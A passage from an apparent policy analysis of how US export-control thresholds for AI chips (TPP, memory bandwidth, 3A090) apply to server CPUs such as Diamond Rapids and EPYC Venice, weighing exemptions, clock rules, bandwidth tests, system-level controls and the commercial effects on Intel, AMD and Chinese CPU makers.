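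Most of the chips that companies buy are much smaller. An AMX processor needs 147 cores to reach 4,800 at 2.0 GHz, and 92 at 3.2 GHz. Intel has cancelled the eight-channel version of Diamond Rapids, which would probably have included the smaller models. Many customers may therefore stay with Xeon 6 until the next generation, Coral Rapids, which is due in 2028 according to the leak.

The average AMX processor in service, with 32 cores at 2.5 GHz, scores 1,311 and would have to become 3.7 times as fast to reach 4,800. Intel's largest core count will have risen from 60 to 256 in under five years, doubling about every 2.3 years. If the average score grows at that rate from the end of 2026, it will reach 4,800 around 2031. It may grow more slowly, because many buyers need only a few cores. AMD still plans Venice models with as few as eight cores, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD's 256-core EPYC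 9996 Venice claims up to a 3.4x jump*.

### Looser limits for fast GPUs

While CPUs approach the threshold, the US government has relaxed its policy on much faster chips. Since January 2026, BIS has reviewed China licences case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. According to calculations in Tom's Hardware's *U.S. posts official H200 and MI325X AI GPU export rules to China*, Nvidia's H200 has a TPP of 15,832 and AMD's MI325X has a TPP of 20,800, so both qualify for case-by-case review.

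Diamond Rapids might not qualify for individual review under the rule. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (2026) describes the rule as covering chips that were on sale in the United States on 13 January 2026, and Diamond Rapids was not. If 3A090 covers CPUs and BIS keeps that date, an application to sell Diamond Rapids to China would face a presumption of denial, while an application for an H200, with nearly twice the score, would get an individual review. BIS can hardly have intended this result, which shows how little the rule's drafters considered CPUs.

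The relaxation also left the 4,800 threshold in place, so a CPU that reaches it still needs a licence, regardless of changes to GPU policy.

### The April 2025 bandwidth notice

Memory bandwidth became a criterion because of the H20, a GPU that Nvidia designed for China. The H20 has a low TPP of 2,368, but it was good at single-user decode because it reads 4,000 gigabytes per second from memory, more than an H100.

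In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. The requirement also covered chips with equivalent memory bandwidth, according to TrendForce's *Restrictions on Export of AI Chips from NVIDIA and AMD to China* (2025). Miller & Chevalier's *Key Takeaways from New BIS Restrictions on AI Chips to China* (2025) reports that BIS appears to have used "is informed" letters, which privately impose a licence requirement on the companies that receive them. The government said it was concerned that buyers might divert the chips to Chinese supercomputers.

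Intel then told Chinese customers that some of its chips would need licences too. The Sun Malaysia's *Intel will need license to export AI chips to Chinese clients*, which carries a Reuters summary of a Financial Times report, gives three limits. A chip needs a licence if it has at least 1,400 gigabytes per second of total DRAM bandwidth, at least 1,100 of input/output bandwidth, or at least 1,700 of the two combined. (DRAM is the memory that holds a processor's working data, and includes the stacked kind.)

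These limits probably don't apply to ordinary server CPUs, but the public evidence doesn't settle it. The report refers to "advanced artificial intelligence processors" and names Intel's Gaudi accelerators, not Xeons. However, the limits contain no exception for CPUs. BIS also acted out of concern about supercomputers, and its supercomputer rule does cover Xeons. The letter to Intel isn't public.

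The answer made little difference in 2025, because almost no Xeon came close to the limits. The exception was Xeon Max, a special version of Sapphire Rapids with four stacks of fast memory in the package. Each stack transfers 128 bytes at a time, 3.2 billion times per second:

4 × 128 × 3.2 billion = 1,638 gigabytes per second

Its ordinary memory adds 307 gigabytes per second. The next generation of server CPUs reaches the same range without stacked memory. Diamond Rapids and Venice both have 16 channels and accept MRDIMMs, a faster type of memory module that makes up to 12.8 billion transfers per second. Sixteen eight-byte channels at that speed also provide 1,638 gigabytes per second.

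In the table, input/output bandwidth is the bandwidth of each chip's PCIe lanes, which connect it to other devices. It excludes links between processors. All figures are in gigabytes per second.

| Processor | DRAM | PCIe, one direction | Combined | Above a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xeon 6980P | 845 | 384 | 1,229 | No |
| Xeon Max 9480 | 1,946 | 320 | 2,266 | Yes |
| Diamond Rapids with standard DDR5-8000 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 2,048 | Yes |
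| Diamond Rapids with MRDIMMs | 1,638 | 1,024 | 2,662 | Yes |
| EPYC 9996 with MRDIMMs | 1,638 | 1,024 | 2,662 | Yes |

Counting PCIe traffic in both directions wouldn't change the last column. The EPYC 9996 is already on sale, has no matrix engine and scores below every TPP threshold at its base clock. The limits in Intel's letter would cover it if read literally, but that letter doesn't bind AMD, and the limits in AMD's letter are unknown.

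The government later assured Nvidia and AMD that it would allow sales of their H20 and MI308 GPUs, according to *U.S. Lifts Ban on AI Chips for China*. That may mean only that BIS agreed to grant licences. There is no sign that it withdrew the limits on Intel.

### Exempting CPUs

BIS could add one sentence to 3A090 to exclude general-purpose processors. Congress has taken this approach in the Chip Security Act. Intel and its customers would no longer have to guess whether the rule covers server CPUs, and China would gain little AI capacity. Sales of 100,000 Xeon 6980P processors would add about 40,000 H100-equivalents measured by peak arithmetic throughput, or 1 percent of China's stock of AI chips, and less in practice.

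The case against an exemption, according to CSET, is that it would make more CPUs available for inference, so Chinese companies could move AI chips from inference to training new models. Some companies have already substituted CPUs for AI chips. CSET gives the example of Naver, a South Korean cloud provider that is replacing Nvidia GPUs with Xeons for certain AI applications. An exemption would still have little effect on China, since most Xeons are already outside the controls.

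Defining a CPU is a more serious problem. The LX2 runs ordinary programs but has as much matrix hardware as some accelerators, and an unconditional exemption for CPUs would encourage other designers to build similar chips. BIS could exempt only CPUs with a performance density below 3.2, a figure it already uses elsewhere in 3A090. At its assumed all-core turbo frequency, the 6980P has a density of about 2.9 and would qualify. An H100, at 19, would not qualify even if Nvidia classified it as a CPU. The LX2 would qualify only if its logic dies covered at least 2,400 square millimetres.

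BIS would have to raise this limit over time, because newer manufacturing processes fit more computing power into the same chip area. Diamond Rapids running at 3.2 GHz would need 4,200 square millimetres of silicon to keep its performance density below 3.2.

### Keeping one threshold for all chips

The simplest choice is to leave the rule as it is and confirm that it covers CPUs. A multiplication is the same operation on any chip, and a uniform threshold gives designers no reason to relabel an accelerator as a CPU. But TPP measures peak speed, and CPUs reach less of their peak in real use, so a CPU does less useful work than a GPU with the same TPP.

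Buyers could also avoid a threshold for individual chips by buying several smaller ones. Four 32-core Xeons have a combined TPP of 5,244, more than the 6980P has at its base clock, and none of the four needs a licence on performance grounds. The buyer would pay for more servers and electricity but would still get the computing power.

CSET expects American companies to respond by making versions for China with the matrix or vector extensions switched off. Intel did something similar when it disabled AVX-512 in its 2021 Alder Lake processors, first through microcode (low-level software loaded into the chip) and later permanently in the hardware. BIS would probably require the permanent method, since an owner might be able to reverse a software change.

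With its AMX matrix engine switched off, a 256-core Diamond Rapids at 2.0 GHz would score about 1,050, below every threshold. It would run databases and websites as before. Prefill and training would become much slower, but single-user decode, one of the AI jobs that CPUs do best, would hardly change.

Intel could also limit AMX instead of removing it. If the 6980P has 2,300 square millimetres of logic silicon, it falls outside both paragraphs of 3A090 when its TPP is below 3,680. Permanently capping AMX code at 1.75 GHz would achieve this and keep 55 percent of the matrix speed the chip reaches at its assumed all-core turbo, while ordinary programs could still run at full speed.

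The Gaudi 3 shows the risk of designing a product around one measure. Tom's Hardware's *Intel's Gaudi 3 is coming to China* describes two slower versions that Intel prepared to meet the performance limits. Both kept 3,700 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth, so the limits of April 2025 covered them. A Diamond Rapids without AMX could face the same problem if BIS applied a bandwidth limit to CPUs.

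### Writing a clock rule for CPUs

CSET recommends that BIS explain how to calculate a CPU's peak speed, including which clock speed to use. This would take little work and would help companies whatever BIS decides about covering CPUs. It would also help chip factories, which need to check whether a customer's design exceeds the thresholds.

The base clock looks like the easiest choice because Intel publishes it for every model. However, Intel sets the base clock, and it can depend on a power setting. Kechichian lists the 288-core Xeon 6990E+ with a base clock of 2.2 GHz at 450 watts and 1.7 GHz at 330 watts. That chip has no AMX, but on a 128-core AMX processor the same 0.5 GHz difference would change the TPP by 1,049 points. A company could lower a chip's TPP by advertising a lower power setting, even if the buyer could later raise that setting.

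The all-core turbo is closer to the theoretical maximum that BIS asks for. A good rule would use the highest speed at which all cores can run matrix code at any power setting the maker allows, and would require the maker to publish that speed. The benefit would be short-lived for the largest chips, because Diamond Rapids exceeds the 4,800 threshold whichever clock speed BIS chooses.

### Adding a bandwidth test

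A bandwidth limit would account for memory bandwidth, which matters for generating text but isn't part of TPP. If BIS used only a bandwidth limit of 1,400 gigabytes per second, it would restrict Venice, a CPU that has no matrix engine and that companies buy mainly for databases and cloud services. A CPU's classification would also depend on its memory modules, which server makers install and owners can replace. For example, Diamond Rapids is above the limit with MRDIMMs and below it with standard DDR5.

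A higher limit would separate CPUs from GPUs better. A limit of 2,000 gigabytes per second, for example, would cover the H20 and the Gaudi 3 but none of the CPUs in the table. Even the AMD processors in Microsoft's HBv5 servers would fall below it. TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #EPYC* gives 6,900 gigabytes per second for four of these processors with stacked memory, or about 1,725 each.

A bandwidth test can't replace TPP, because some AI chips have slow memory. Crescent Island, Intel's forthcoming GPU for inference, uses up to 480 gigabytes of LPDDR5X, the low-power memory found in laptops and phones. Its bandwidth will probably be well below that of GPUs with stacked memory. Controlling only chips with both high TPP and high bandwidth would exempt CPUs, but it would also exempt such a GPU. BIS could avoid this by applying this two-part test only to CPUs, but it would again need a definition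 of a CPU.

### Controlling large systems

BIS could restrict large collections of CPUs rather than individual ones. This would match the risk better, since one Xeon can't train a large model but tens of thousands might. BIS already restricts large collections of chips through its supercomputer rule and the November 2026 rule on overseas data centres. To be sure the data-centre rule covers CPUs, BIS would have to extend it beyond chips in 3A090 and related entries.

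The extended rule would affect more ordinary data centres each year. Reaching its limit of 12 million TPP takes about 2,860 of today's largest Xeons at their base clock, but only 1,430 Diamond Rapids processors at 2.0 GHz, which fit in 715 two-socket servers. A data centre of that size could be running online shops or company email. If the rule covered general-purpose servers, BIS would have to exempt many more uses than it does now.

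A system rule is also hard to enforce, because a distributor selling a few hundred processors at a time may never learn that they all end up in one building. The rule works best with cloud operators, who can add up what each customer rents.

BIS is taking public comments on the November rule until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and the method of adding up computing power as key issues for industry. Intel could submit a comment asking whether CPUs count.

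Of these options, an exemption with a density limit, combined with controls on very large systems, would fit the evidence best. It would exempt the sales that matter least for AI and still cover chips like the LX2. BIS would have to keep two limits up to date, which is less work than licensing a growing range of Xeons.

### CSET's recommendations two years on

CSET made three recommendations in case BIS kept its controls on CPUs, and BIS has acted on only one. CSET wanted chip factories to have a warning sign that didn't depend on high-bandwidth memory, and BIS largely provided one in January 2025 with its presumption based on 30 billion transistors. BIS hasn't issued the guidance CSET recommended on calculating peak speed.

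CSET's remaining recommendation is that BIS consider controlling licences for CPU intellectual property if it controls the chips. Designers of AI chips usually create their own instruction sets, but most CPU designers license theirs, or whole cores, from another company. A Chinese company that can't buy a fast CPU could therefore license the design and make its own. The recommendation matters more than it did in 2024 because the LX2 uses Arm's instruction set, including SME. BIS doesn't appear to have introduced such a control.

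Such a control might come too late to have much effect. Chinese designers can already build SME hardware, and RISC-V, a rival instruction set, is an open standard that anyone can use without buying a licence. Licences for finished core designs would be easier to restrict.

### What Intel and AMD could lose

China's 27 percent share of Intel's revenue in 2023 covers all products, and most of the processors it includes are for personal computers or are too slow to need a licence. Intel's data-centre division had revenue of $4.1 billion in the first quarter of 2025, according to Converge Digest's *Intel Holds Revenue Steady in Q1* (2025). At that rate, its annual revenue would be $16.4 billion, and 27 percent of that would be $4.4 billion from China.

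If a tenth of those sales were chips above 4,800, a complete ban on them would cost Intel about $440 million a year, a little under 1 percent of its total revenue at the time. If Chinese customers lost confidence and stopped buying Xeons, the loss would be ten times as large. Both figures are probably higher now, because server CPU prices and sales rose in 2026.

While CPUs are in short supply, Intel could sell elsewhere any processors it couldn't sell to China. Intel's Kira Boyko told Tom's Hardware in June 2026 that the company was deciding how to allocate CPUs between customers "daily, in some cases". A licence requirement imposed during the shortage would therefore cost little in lost sales, though Intel would still have to pay for compliance and possibly for a separate Chinese version. Once supply catches up, Intel could no longer make up lost Chinese sales elsewhere.

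AMD has less at stake until it adds a matrix engine. Digital Citizen gives a list price of $14,904 for the EPYC 9996, so losing sales of 100,000 comparable chips would cost AMD up to $1.5 billion in revenue. A successor of the same size with a full-speed version of ACE would fall under 3A090.a, if the entry covers CPUs, but a slow version could keep it out.

Nvidia's experience in 2025 shows that a sudden change in export controls can cost a chipmaker more than the controls themselves. Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge when BIS restricted the H20, a chip it had designed to comply with the earlier limits, and the government reversed the restriction within months. CPU makers would have an easier time because they could sell leftover general-purpose chips to other customers.

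### Chinese CPU makers

CSET warns that controls could push Chinese customers towards domestic CPUs from Loongson, Huawei's chip arm HiSilicon and Alibaba's T-Head. Even narrow restrictions might do this, because buyers would expect the United States to restrict more models later. Chinese designers would then gain revenue and experience, and American controls on CPUs would matter less.

Chinese makers couldn't replace American suppliers quickly. If China buys a fifth of the world's x86 server CPUs, it needs about 6 million a year. TrendForce's market forecast for 2026 implies that all the smaller makers combined, including Huawei, will supply only about 1.6 million. The 2025 rule for chip factories also makes it hard for Chinese designers to have large CPUs made abroad.

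Chinese customers still seem to prefer American processors. In 2026 they signed long-term deals with Intel and AMD despite steep price rises. If only the largest Xeons needed licences, most customers would probably buy smaller Xeons rather than rewrite their software for a Chinese instruction set.

LineShine's state-backed operators did without American processors, and the customers most interested in training AI on CPUs probably have the same access to domestic chips. Controls on large Xeons would therefore mainly affect commercial cloud companies, which have the least reason to train AI on CPUs.
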